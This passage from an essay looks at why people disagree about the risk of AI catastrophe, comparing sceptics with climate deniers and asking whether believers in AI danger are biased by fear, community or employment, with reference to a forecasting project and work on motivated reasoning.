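Nobody has evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe comparable to the evidence for climate change. Estimates rely heavily on theoretical arguments and expert judgement about events that have never occurred, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* acknowledges. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the difficulty with a die that has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Most of the uncertainty about AI likewise comes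 from ignorance rather than randomness. Studying why some researchers expect a catastrophe and others doubt it would not reveal how likely one is.

Some AI sceptics sound like climate deniers. In *Climate change denial and beliefs about science*, Kovaka (2019) argues that some people consider themselves on the side of science while rejecting what they know most climate scientists accept. Her evidence includes Kahan's test of climate knowledge. Kovaka suggests that these people have mistaken ideas about good science, and that organised campaigns exploit those ideas to make climate research seem substandard. Partisan loyalty then makes the criticism attractive.

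One of Field's respondents similarly appealed to scientific standards, writing that anyone "with a scientific brain" knows not to extrapolate from a few data points. The same complaint is much weaker against climate science, which has a well-tested physical explanation for the trend. Theories of AI catastrophe have no equivalent, so it is reasonable to ask for better evidence, but not to reject everything short of an actual catastrophe. Most of the sceptics in the forecasting project would accept less than that. Rosenberg and colleagues report that these sceptics would typically update their views if real systems demonstrated the dangerous capabilities that the theories predict.

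If such demonstrations accumulated and AI researchers came to agree about the danger, continued doubt would look more like climate denial. The psychological explanations might then help show why some people resisted the evidence, but they cannot substitute for that evidence.

### The same charge against believers

People who believe in the danger may have motives too. They may be frightened, their friends may share their views, and some earn their living from AI safety. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses how people dismiss others' views by attributing biases to them.

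A sceptic in the forecasting project accused the concerned group of spending too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity" and imagining scenarios of doom. The accusation has some basis, because the organisers found the group through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Members may therefore have shared friends, reading and employers. But most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who also share a community and habits of thought.

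Fear's role is as hard to establish in believers as in doubters. Frightened people may overestimate a danger, but people who think AI will probably kill their children have good reason to be frightened. Field's reading experiment offers little support for the idea that fear causes belief, since the vivid scenario had much the same effect on respondents as the news article.

The changes in the forecasts are also some evidence that group loyalty alone doesn't explain the disagreement. None of the concerned participants raised their estimates during the project, and those who lowered them after governments began to pay attention were responding to relevant news. Some of the sceptics' forecasts rose and others fell. But people strongly attached to their side could still make small adjustments, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of the disagreement comes from motives unrelated to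 evidence.

People are unlikely to learn through introspection whether their beliefs come from evidence or from motivated reasoning. Carter and McKenna imagine Diane, a careful student who believes in climate change because the evidence seems good to her. She then learns from research on motivated reasoning that people are poor judges of why they believe things. On some influential theories, her belief may no longer be justified, though Carter and McKenna do not say for certain that she should lose confidence. An AI researcher who reads the same studies should have the same worry, whether or not she expects a catastrophe.

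An outsider who ignores the sceptics because of their professional camp should therefore ignore the believers too, unless she has evidence that one side is more biased. Researchers could look for that evidence by asking students to estimate the risk before they choose a career, and again after they have gone into safety research, universities or industry. If students who went on to different careers had disagreed from the start, their beliefs would be influencing their choice of career. If their estimates diverged only after they took jobs, and moved towards those of their new colleagues, the colleagues would be influencing their beliefs. Researchers could then ask the students for their reasons, to see whether they had learned better arguments or just adopted their colleagues' opinion.
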